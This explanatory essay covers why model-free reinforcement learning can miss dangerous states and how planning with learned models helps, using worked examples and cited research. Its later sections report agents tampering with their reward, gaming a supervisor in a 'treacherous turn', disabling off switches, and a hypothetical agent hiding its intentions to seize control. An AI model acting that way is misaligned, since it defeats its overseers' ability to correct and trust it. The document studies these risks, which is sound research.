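# Why model-free reinforcement learning can fail to foresee dangerous states, and planning with imagined futures as a remedy

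## What are model-free learning, planning and a dangerous state?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and, more recently, language models. Much of it is model-free, meaning the program adjusts its behaviour directly from the rewards it has received, without building a model to predict what its actions will do. A long-standing worry is that, because such programs don't work out where their actions lead, they can get into situations where harm can no longer be avoided. A common proposal is to add a learned model of the surroundings, so that the program can simulate actions and reject those that end badly before it acts. Both the worry and the proposal depend on terms that people often use loosely.

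Most of the vocabulary comes from the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The learner is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state. For a car, the state is its position and speed and the location of any obstacles. The agent picks an action, such as pressing the brake. The environment then makes a transition to a next state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which in general gives a probability for each action in each state. Only reward makes an outcome good or bad for the agent, so anything the designers care about but leave out of the reward has no influence on what the agent learns.

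The agent's goal is a large return, the sum of rewards over time, and the usual definition gives later rewards less weight:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward ten steps after the next one keeps about 90% of its weight, while a reward 500 steps after the next one keeps less than 1%. This matters for safety because a harm far enough in the future hardly changes the sum, even if it is certain, unless the penalty for it is enormous.

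When the agent chooses an action, most of the return still lies in the future, so it relies on estimates. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and the action-value function $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because rewards regularly follow it, and a state that gives a reward can have a low value because penalties regularly follow it. A simple model-free agent's only foresight comes from its estimates of these values.

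Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is the classic way to learn them without a model. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the reward just received and the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the state just reached. Their sum is a new estimate of what the last action was worth. Subtracting the old estimate gives an error, and the entry moves by a fraction $\alpha$ of that error. $S_{t+1}$ is the state the agent actually reached, and the rule never computes which state would follow this action or any other.

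Suppose all the entries start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The agent accelerates in some state, crashes, receives a reward of −100 and has to start again. The entry for accelerating in that state falls to −50, and after a second such crash to −75. The entries for the preceding state have not changed. They can fall only when the agent passes through that state again, and only if every action in the later state has a negative entry, because the rule takes the maximum. The effect of a crash therefore spreads back through the table one state at a time, and each step requires more experience.

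### What each kind of learner stores

A model-free agent stores a policy, value estimates, or both. A model-based agent may store these too, but it also keeps a model that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. A model that is learned is also called a world model. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes current usage, in which a method is model-based if it learns or is given the transition dynamics and reward function, and then uses them to simulate experience for planning. Sutton and Barto define planning as any way of choosing a course of action by "considering possible future situations before they are actually experienced". They describe model-free methods as explicit trial-and-error learners and almost the opposite of planning.

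Their example of a rat in a maze shows what the extra component adds. The rat passes two forks in a row and ends up in one of several goal boxes. Going left and then right leads to the best box, with a reward of 4, while going right twice leads to a reward of 3. Once the rat has learned this, an experimenter puts it directly into the box that held the reward of 4, where the reward is now 1. A model-based rat corrects one entry in its reward model, plans again, and turns right twice on its next run, even though it hasn't walked to the changed box since the reward dropped. A model-free rat has learned values only for turns at forks, and it made no turns to reach the box this time, so those values stay the same. It keeps turning left and then right until it has walked that route, perhaps many times, and the values have fallen far enough. If the box held something harmful instead of a smaller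 reward, the rat's situation would be roughly the one that worries safety researchers.

An agent can use both model-free learning and planning, and Sutton and Barto think there are good reasons to. Planning can react to a change that the agent has not yet experienced through its own actions, but any error in the model carries over into the plan. Model-free learning needs no model, but its stored values take more experience to become accurate.

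The term "model-free" describes the training procedure, which neither fits nor consults a predictor of the next state. A lookup table trained this way contains only values, but a large neural network might still learn a model internally. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent that does well enough across a wide enough range of goals must have learned an implicit world model, however it was trained, and that this model becomes more accurate as the agent improves or can handle longer goals. Whether networks trained without a model also *plan* with what they have learned is a separate empirical question.

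### When a state is already lost

"Dangerous" needs similar care, because the moment of harm and the moment at which harm becomes unavoidable are usually different moments. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, draw the line in a way that is worth adopting throughout. They suppose that an engineer can write down a set of unacceptable states, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$. Their examples include a robot colliding hard with itself, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient's blood glucose spiking. A state in this set is a safety violation. A state $s$ is irrecoverable if it is not in the set but every possible sequence of actions from it leads into the set. In symbols, with $T(s,a)$ for the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$:

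$$s \notin \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}, \text{ and for all } a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots \text{ there is a } t \text{ with } s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}, \text{ where } s_0 = s,\; s_{t+1} = T(s_t,a_t)$$

An unsafe state is one that is either a violation or irrecoverable, and all other states are safe. (The name of the set is a little unlucky, since $\mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$ holds only the violations.)

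Two cars approaching a pedestrian illustrate an irrecoverable state. The agent in each car controls only the accelerator and the brake. The first car has not yet committed a violation, but its state is irrecoverable because, at its present position and speed, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The second car is further back and can still slow down. If its agent looks several steps ahead, it can brake in time and avoid entering an irrecoverable state.

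Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, the state is irrecoverable, but at 40 metres it is safe. At half the speed, the car stops in a little over 6 metres, so even 20 metres is safe. Danger depends on the combination of distance, speed and brakes, so a list of bad places on the road could not identify the dangerous states.

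The length of the lookahead also matters. An agent 40 metres away that looks only one second ahead will predict that, if it holds its speed, it will be 20 metres from the pedestrian without having hit anything. It will miss that holding speed puts it in an irrecoverable state. If it looks the full 2.5 seconds ahead, it will predict that holding speed for another second leads to a collision whatever it does afterwards. Thomas and colleagues point out that, in general, the car never has to look further ahead than the time it needs to stop, and they use a bound of this kind to prove safety under certain conditions.

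In these definitions, the engineer specifies the violations but not which states are irrecoverable, because that would take knowledge of the dynamics. For example, an engineer can prohibit collisions without knowing a car's braking distance on a wet road. The irrecoverable states still have to be identified, and an agent can do this either by predicting where its actions lead or by entering those states and seeing what happens.

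The definition assumes a deterministic world, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. On real roads, ice or a pedestrian who may jump back makes the result uncertain. The condition "leads to a violation whatever the agent does" then has to become a statement about probabilities, and someone has to decide what probability is too high.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) uses a looser term, "danger states", for states from which the agent can reach a catastrophe within a small number of steps. The car at 40 metres might well be in a danger state, but that state is not irrecoverable, because the driver can still avoid a catastrophe. A warning that goes off in danger states leaves time to prevent the catastrophe, which is no longer possible once the state is irrecoverable.

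### Two versions of the claim

With these terms in place, the claim about model-free learning splits into two versions that are easy to run together.

*From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (Patsantzis, 2025) states that "a model-free agent cannot plan", which comes close to the strong claim that model-free learners cannot anticipate danger. The statement is right, and nearly true by definition, about how a simple model-free agent picks an action, but the agent's *behaviour* need not be short-sighted. In the same work, Patsantzis used a planner with a model to train a controller without one, on mazes and on lake maps with wide open areas. The controller solved every navigation problem that the planner had solved. The planner had looked ahead during training, but the controller did not look ahead itself.

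The definition of value supports the same conclusion. A value is a prediction about the future, though it gives only an expected total and not how that total comes about. After enough crashes, a Q-learning agent will have a low estimate for holding its speed at 40 metres, and it will brake in time without predicting the next state. *Intrinsic Fear* adds a separately trained network to a Q-learning agent. The network estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, and a high estimate lowers the value that the agent learns. This agent anticipates danger in an ordinary sense of the word, without a model of what the next state will be. The strong form of the claim therefore looks too strong, even before anyone examines whether a large network plans internally.

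In its weak form, the claim is that model-free learners must usually meet a danger before they learn to avoid it. Thomas and colleagues argue that such algorithms typically have no way to use an engineer's prior knowledge of what counts as a violation, and so "must encounter some safety violations before learning to avoid them". This claim holds despite the objections above. The Q-learning agent brakes in good time only after enough crashes, and the fear network needs examples of danger to learn from. Even Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge on the right values only if the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action, including the pairs that end in a collision. The claim is limited to what usually happens because a network may apply what it learned from one hazard to a similar one, and how far it can do so has to be measured.

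An agent can end up in an unsafe state for two different reasons, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) separates in its survey of how machine-learning systems cause accidents. The first is a flawed objective. If a cleaning robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands on the shortest path, it will probably knock the vase over, even if it has learned perfectly from unlimited data. The second is limited experience under a sound objective. A robot trying out ways of mopping may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet because it has not yet learned that this is dangerous.

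An agent may cause an accident because it lacks experience or because its reward does not discourage the harm enough. One way to tell these causes apart is to imagine that the agent knew every consequence exactly but had the same reward. If it would then avoid the harm, it lacked experience, and a model that predicts consequences could have supplied some of it. If it would still cause the harm, a model alone is no remedy, because an agent that plans for the same reward will foresee the broken vase but not count it as a loss. Both causes can be present, as when a car's agent has not yet discovered that it can crash and the penalty for crashing is also too small to deter it. Further training under the same reward gives a rough practical test, since it should make accidents caused by inexperience rarer, but not those that the reward makes worthwhile.

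## Why can maximising reward lead an agent into danger?

Consider an agent that has to choose between two roads, with a discount factor of 0.99. The safe road pays a reward of 1 per step for ever, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The fast road pays 3 per step, but each step carries a 1% chance of a crash, which ends the episode and with it all further reward. (The agent still collects the 3 for the step on which it crashes.) The value of the fast road is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of still being on the road afterwards, which has a probability of 0.99:

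$$V_{\text{fast}} = 3 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times V_{\text{fast}}, \quad \text{so} \quad V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{3}{1 - 0.9801} = \frac{3}{0.0199} \approx 151$$

An agent that maximises return therefore takes the fast road, and if it stays there, it will almost certainly crash eventually. Its chance of being intact is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The agent makes this choice with correct estimates of both values, 151 for the fast road and 100 for the alternative.

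A planner with a perfect model of both roads does the same sum and makes the same choice. Its foresight may even get it into danger sooner, because it can choose the fast road at its first step, whereas a Q-learning agent first needs some experience of both roads.

An agent that crashes loses all the reward it would have earned later. How much that loss affects its choice depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, the safe road is worth 1,000 and the fast road about 273, so the agent takes the safe road. Below about 0.995, it takes the fast road. Two agents with the same rewards and knowledge can therefore choose different roads because of a parameter that engineers may have set for reasons unrelated to safety.

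### Harm that the reward leaves out

Many harms, such as the cleaning robot's broken vase, don't reduce the agent's reward. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent may then cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. If going around a vase takes two extra steps and each step reduces the reward by 1, the agent's reward is 2 higher when it breaks the vase.

Researchers call this kind of harm a side effect, and use the term safe exploration for avoiding harmful actions during training. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) class side effects as a problem of reward design and safe exploration as a problem of learning. Methods for one problem only partly solve the other. For example, an agent trained to avoid risk will try not to get trapped or damaged, because either would lower its reward, but it will keep breaking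 vases if this doesn't affect its reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents small test worlds that separate these problems. In each world, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. It receives a reward, while the researchers score its behaviour with a performance function that it never sees. In some worlds the reward and performance functions differ because the reward omits something the designers care about. In others they are identical, so any harm must come from another source, such as inexperience.

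In the side-effects world, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and -1 for every step. A box stands in the way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out again. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, and from there it could push it back. The hidden performance function subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for a box next to a continuous wall, but the reward does not depend on the box's position.

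Leike and colleagues trained two model-free agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run, using 20 random seeds and dropping the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to collect a high reward but ignored whether they could undo what they did to the box. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with harm that the reward doesn't measure. The agents are now old and the worlds are tiny, so this is weak evidence about what current systems do. But the short route would still earn a stronger optimiser of the same reward more, with or without a model.

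Their island world tests safe exploration instead. A robot has to reach a goal without touching the surrounding water, which breaks it and ends the episode. Here the reward and the performance function agree. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Leike and colleagues argue that problems like this tend to correct themselves, because an agent collects more reward as it overcomes its inexperience, though it may do damage while it learns. An agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct the fault, so they suggest that safety research should give faulty rewards higher priority.

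### Penalties and constraints

A designer who knows about a harm can subtract a penalty from the reward each time it occurs. On the fast road, a crash penalty of $P$ lowers the expected reward per step by $0.01P$. The agent moves to the safe road when

$$\frac{3 - 0.01P}{0.0199} < 100, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad P > 101$$

A penalty of 50 leaves the agent on the fast road, even though it is much larger than the reward of 3. The threshold of 101 holds only for these numbers. If the fast road gave a reward of 4 per step, the threshold would be 201. To set the penalty, the designer has to know roughly how likely a crash is and how much the agent gains by risking one. Guaranteeing safety with a penalty requires further assumptions about the dynamics.

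The other usual repair is a constraint, which keeps harm out of the reward and puts a limit on it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_{t+1}\right] \le d$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, $C$ is a separate cost signal, say 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the limit. The designer no longer has to choose a reward penalty for a crash, but still has to define the cost and choose the limit. Always taking the fast road has an expected discounted cost of 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.50, so a limit of 0.1 rules out that policy however much reward it earns.

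However, a limit on expected cost can still allow crashes. An agent that takes the fast road in one episode out of six, and the safe road otherwise, has an expected cost of about 0.08. This satisfies the constraint, even though nearly every fast episode ends in a crash. Discounting weakens the limit further by reducing the cost of an almost certain crash to only 0.50.

The island world's constraint is stricter because the robot's distance from the water must stay above zero at every step, including during learning. A2C and Rainbow received this distance as extra information, but they had no way to treat it as a constraint and ignored it.

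Penalties and constraints work only for harms that the designer has thought of. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded manoeuvre that takes over whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is sensible when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. In an office full of vases, sockets and walls, or on a power grid, the list of possible harms may be too long to write down.

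One response is to penalise change in general. The crudest version penalises any difference between the present state and the starting state, and Amodei and colleagues note that such an agent would resist every change, including changes other people make. A better version compares the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had been passive. Someone still has to define "passive", and suddenly stopping does not qualify for a robot carrying a heavy box.

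Krakovna and colleagues tried a different approach, which rewards the agent for keeping its options open. Their idea is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place, and it can't put flowers in a broken vase. The agent's bonus in state $s$ is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

Each $i$ is a possible future task with its own goal state, and $F(i)$ is the task's probability. In a deterministic world, $V_i^*(s)$ is $\gamma^n$ if the goal is $n$ steps away and 0 if the agent can no longer reach it. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one.

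They tested the bonus with Q-learning agents. Without it, the agents caused one side effect per episode in a world with a vase, one in the box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and two in a coin-collecting world with two boxes. With the exact bonus, they caused none. The exact method ran out of memory in a world with three boxes, where a neural-network approximation reduced the side effects from three to about one. Since all the agents used Q-learning, changing the reward was enough to prevent the side effects in the first three worlds, without switching from model-free learning to planning.

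The bonus also created a new problem. In another of their worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent took the sushi off the belt because some possible future tasks involve it. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by counting only the future tasks that the agent could still have completed if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The exact version of this method stopped the interference. The designer no longer has to list the harms, but has to choose the default policy and the range of future tasks.

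They also describe a case in which an accurate prediction still gives the wrong incentive. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose that at each step the agent compares the predicted results of acting and of doing nothing from that moment on. When it opens the door, it foresees the broken vase but accepts the penalty because it has to get out. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door and walks away. If it compared the outcome with a world in which it had done nothing from the start, it would have a reason to close the door.

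### Can foresight make a bad goal worse?

In the examples of the two roads and the vase, a model of the consequences doesn't change which behaviour the agent prefers. Such a model can make things worse when the agent can change its own reward.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, works through a hypothetical example. The people who run a planning agent don't expect to get its reward function right first time, so they give it an input terminal through which they can send improved versions. At each step, the agent's reward comes from whatever function is in the terminal at that step. The first function counts new paperclips. The agent can choose between two actions:

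- Making paperclips yields 10 now and leaves the terminal alone, so the next step can yield at most 10 more.
- Using its own actuators to enter a new reward function yields 0 now. The new function pays $10^{10000}$ per step regardless of what happens, so the next step yields $10^{10000}$.

The planner adds up the predicted rewards and rewrites the reward function. It treats people who might stop it as obstacles. Even if the model predicts only a 1% chance of winning a fight with them, 1% of $10^{10000}$ is still far more reward than it could get by making paperclips, so it starts the fight. The terminal was there to correct mistakes in the goal, but because the model accurately predicts the reward for using it, the planner pursues it over everything else in the environment.

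Holtman made these numbers up, and the example depends on a reward with no upper limit. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping the reward, which would remove the reason to take extreme gambles that are unlikely to succeed. They note that a cap doesn't prevent easy tricks, such as a cleaning robot closing its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem more generally. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, as Holtman's agent does, from tampering with its input, the information about the world that the function receives. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would increase the reward it observes. This definition applies to anything that optimises a reward signal, whether or not it plans. They leave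 open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to act on such a goal, since "competence often precedes comprehension".

An agent can pursue reward to its own harm without much comprehension. In experiments in the 1950s, rats could press a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of the brain through an electrode, and they pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. Another of the 2017 gridworlds creates a similar problem for an artificial agent, which earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. If the agent steps onto a cell with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

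Model-free agents can therefore learn to tamper, but only after they stumble on it and receive the inflated reward. That is easy when the bucket is a few cells away, but much harder when tampering takes a long series of steps that give no reward until the last one. A planner with a good enough model could find such a series without ever having tried it, so here foresight adds to the danger. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering to become more common as agents become more capable, including through better planning and prediction in unfamiliar environments.

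*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which a capable agent could overwrite the memory location that holds its reward. The paper argues that by doing so the agent would get the maximum reward at every step for as long as nobody switched it off. It would therefore have reasons to preserve itself and to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take control. The paper describes this takeover scenario as speculative. The argument also assumes that the agent maximises future reward as such, which many learning algorithms don't exactly do.

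### When a supervisor overrides the agent

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) compared what agents learn under four model-free algorithms when a supervisor sometimes replaces the action they choose. An agent might learn to avoid the supervisor or carry on as if there were none. Langlois and Everitt found that the outcome depends on what the algorithm optimises.

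Q-learning updates its estimates with the value of the best action in the next state. It doesn't account for the possibility that a supervisor will block that action, so in the long run it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Sarsa is similar but uses the value of one particular next action instead of the best one. With a supervisor present, that can be the action the agent's policy proposes ("virtual" Sarsa) or the action the supervisor lets through ("empirical" Sarsa). Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, while empirical Sarsa takes future interventions into account. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that collect more total reward, so a supervisor who affects that total also affects what they learn.

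Langlois and Everitt built a test in which the agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3. They also used smaller versions of two of the 2017 gridworlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it, and in the other it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

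| Algorithm | Where it chooses to act | In the simulation | In reality | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | Yes | No |

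In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it can gain more by not cooperating. Selecting for total reward was enough to produce this behaviour, even though no part of the algorithm predicts what the supervisor will do.

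Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned less because the supervisor caught them repeatedly. Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best of the four because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious. Both algorithms ignore changes to their actions. An agent that does this will leave its off switch alone, but it will also ignore damage to itself, which is a disadvantage in the whisky world. Langlois and Everitt's proofs of what the algorithms learn apply to lookup tables and require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so they don't carry over directly to large networks.

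These results suggest that a planner's behaviour under supervision will depend on what its model contains. If the model includes the effect of the off switch, the planner can predict that disabling the switch will protect its reward. Holtman designs a planner whose model leaves that effect out. In the futures it imagines, the agent carries on as before even if someone presses the switch, so it has no direct reason to prevent the press. It may still have an indirect reason. For example, a planner rewarded for making paperclips might predict that threatening people would get it more paperclips, and that the threat would work better if it first blocked their access to the switch.

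### Judging imagined futures by the current reward

Holtman's repair for the input terminal is also a change to the imagined futures. Write $i_t$ for the reward function that is in the terminal at step $t$, and $x_t$ for the rest of the environment. The unsafe planner maximises the first of these sums, and the safer one maximises the second:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, i_t(x_t, x_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \sum_t \gamma^t\, i_0(x_t, x_{t+1})$$

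The safer planner scores every future step with $i_0$, the function in force when it makes the plan. Production yields 10 paperclips at the first step, while entering a new function yields 0. Entering the new function also doesn't change how the planner scores the second step, so the agent makes paperclips. People can still send an update through the terminal, and the agent will use it the next time it plans.

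Everitt and colleagues call this principle current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to earlier theoretical work. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), one such analysis, from 2016, concluded that an agent can safely modify itself if, and only if, it judges possible futures by its current utility function. Amodei and colleagues suggest a related method called model lookahead. Designers lose control of the reward once an agent has replaced its reward function, but they can give the agent a negative reward for planning to replace it. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict.

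The principle is easiest to apply to a planner, because a planner already imagines explicit futures that can be scored. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adapts it to practical value-based learning, the family that includes Q-learning, and also applies it to cases where the agent doesn't tamper directly with its reward or sensors.

Scoring futures with the current reward function does not improve that function, so the agent would still take the fast road of the two. It also does not solve the bucket problem, because the current function would still give a high score to tomatoes that only look watered. Everitt and colleagues use a separate design principle for tampering with the input. Holtman adds that his agent is indifferent only to the *signal* from the terminal, and could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. He proposes putting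 the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a supply of scrap that is easier to get.

Altering the imagined futures can also have odd consequences. In the safer planner's model, people have a terminal that doesn't work. In some of Holtman's earlier simulations, the imagined people responded by attacking the agent, which changed what the agent did in reality.

Another option is to shorten the horizon. Holtman describes a planner that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and therefore never pursues a scheme whose reward comes later than that. People can oversee it more easily, and mistakes in how the reward treats the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. But a short horizon also makes a car miss the point at which it has to brake. The horizon has to be long enough for the planner to foresee irrecoverable states, but a longer horizon also allows more elaborate ways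 of exploiting the reward.

*MONA* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by having the agent optimise over a short horizon while an overseer's approval accounts for longer-term effects. In one of its test worlds, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, although the designers want only one box there. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. An agent that plans far enough ahead can block the camera with a box and then push every box into the hole. With two boxes, this raises its reward from 1 to 2 but lowers its score on the designers' intended reward from 1 to 0.

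In this test, the approval came from the values of an optimal policy for the intended reward, with random noise added to imitate an imperfect overseer. It therefore already reflected the correct goal and the long-term consequences of actions. A real overseer would have to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

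## Why does learning by trial and error notice a danger only after meeting it?

Even if the reward penalises the harm heavily enough that an agent with full knowledge would avoid it, an inexperienced agent can still cause the harm. A simple example with a short corridor shows how.

An agent at a junction can go round a corridor, for a reward of −1, or enter it. Inside, it can only move forward, through states A, B and C and then into a crash with a reward of −100. The agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and all value estimates starting at zero. Once it has tried going round, its estimate for that action is −1, so it prefers to enter as long as its estimate for entering stays at zero.

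| After crash | Forward from C | Forward from B | Forward from A | Enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −100 | −99 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −100 | −99 | −98.01 | 0 |
| 4 | −100 | −99 | −98.01 | −97.03 |

Each crash moves the warning back by one state, so the warning takes four crashes to reach the junction, the only place where the agent has a choice. The first three crashes produce warnings only about A, B and C, where a warning is useless because the agent can't recover from any of them. On the fourth run, the entry for stepping into A changes as soon as the agent takes that step, but by then it can't turn back.

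A learning rate of 1 also favours the learner. At a rate of 0.1, the learned value of entering is only about −0.01 after four crashes, and it takes ten crashes to fall below −1, the true value of going round.

An agent can learn about the danger faster with other methods. If it waits until the episode ends and then updates every entry with the return that followed, it assigns entering the corridor a value of −97.03 after a single crash. Replaying the stored steps of that crash in reverse order has the same effect. Both methods still need a crash, because until then the agent has no experience that distinguishes this corridor from a harmless one.

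A planner with no prior knowledge would be no better off. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) point out in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that no method can guarantee safety in the first steps of learning without some prior knowledge, such as a set of safe states to start from. Their agent is told in advance which actions are immediately dangerous, but it still has to learn which states are irrecoverable, such as the state of a tightrope walker who has lost their balance but not yet fallen.

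In tabular Q-learning, learning that a crash carries a penalty of 100 does not change the agent's value estimates at the junction until it has experienced the steps between the junction and the crash. A planner can combine knowledge of the penalty with what it has learned elsewhere about how movement works, and may then reject a corridor it has never entered.

### Random exploration and delayed harm

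A model-free agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, usually by acting at random some of the time. Suppose an agent walks 20 steps along the edge of a drop, picks a random action on a fifth of its steps, and one of its four actions leads over the edge. Each step has a 5% chance of a fall, so the agent falls on about 64% of its walks, even if its value estimates are perfect. Exploring less would reduce falls but slow learning.

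*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which random exploration has very bad results. In Pommerman, a version of the console game *Bomberman*, agents move around a board of walls and wooden blocks and try to blow each other up. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay put or place a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later, and its flames kill any agent within range, including the one that placed it. The only reward comes at the end of the game, which can last 800 steps.

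Kartal and colleagues calculated that if an agent places a bomb on a typical starting board and then moves at random, the bomb kills it 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the corner it starts in. At a 40% risk of death per bomb, its chance of surviving five bombs is about 8%. In their worst case, an agent places a powerful bomb at the end of a corridor and then has five choices at each of nine steps. It survives in only one of the 5⁹ (nearly two million) possible sequences.

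The delay is a problem because the agent's survival depends on how it moves between placing the bomb and the explosion. If it moves badly, placing bombs is a bad choice, and a model-free learner will estimate this correctly. It then stops placing bombs and never gets the practice it needs to escape them. Kartal and colleagues note that learners in this game commonly settle on placing no bombs at all. This protects them from their own bombs but removes their only means of attack. The reward can also mislead them, because an agent often wins when its opponent blows itself up, and learning then reinforces whatever the agent happened to be doing.

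Kartal and colleagues added a planner, Monte Carlo tree search, to the training of a model-free learner, A3C. The search uses a simulator to try out possible moves, continues each line of play with random moves, and picks the move that led to the best results. A3C trained with 24 processes playing in parallel, and in one of them the search chose the moves. The network also learned to imitate those moves, and all the processes shared what it learned. The search was shallow, with only 75 or 150 simulated continuations per move.

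Kartal and colleagues tested this on a smaller board with two players. Against an opponent that never moved, the combined method learned much faster than plain A3C over 12 hours of training. Over three days against a competent scripted opponent, it learned faster and also found a better policy. The version with 75 simulations learned faster than the one with 150. They attribute this to the quicker search producing more moves to imitate in the same time. At 150 simulations, three searching processes did better than one, but six did no better than three.

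Each result comes from only three training runs. Kartal and colleagues say that the agents killed themselves less often, but the learning curves show reward, not the number of suicides, and cover only the processes that played without search. The search used the game's own simulator, so errors in a learned model couldn't affect it. As with Patsantzis's maze controller, the planning took place during training, and the resulting network could act without it.

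### Forgetting a danger already learned

In a lookup table, the estimated value of entering the corridor stays at −97.03 for as long as the agent avoids it. A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so training on other states can erase what it learned about the corridor.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show this happening in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network in place of Q-learning's table. A DQN trains on samples from a replay memory of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops adding examples of it to the memory, and the old examples eventually drop out. Nothing then keeps the value estimates for the dangerous actions low, and the policy can drift until the agent has the same accident again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this,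 because the penalty disappears from the memory with the experience.

Keeping every experience slows this process but doesn't stop it. If an agent crashes 100 times in its first 100,000 steps and never again, crashes make up one in 1,000 stored steps at that point, but only one in 100,000 after ten million steps.

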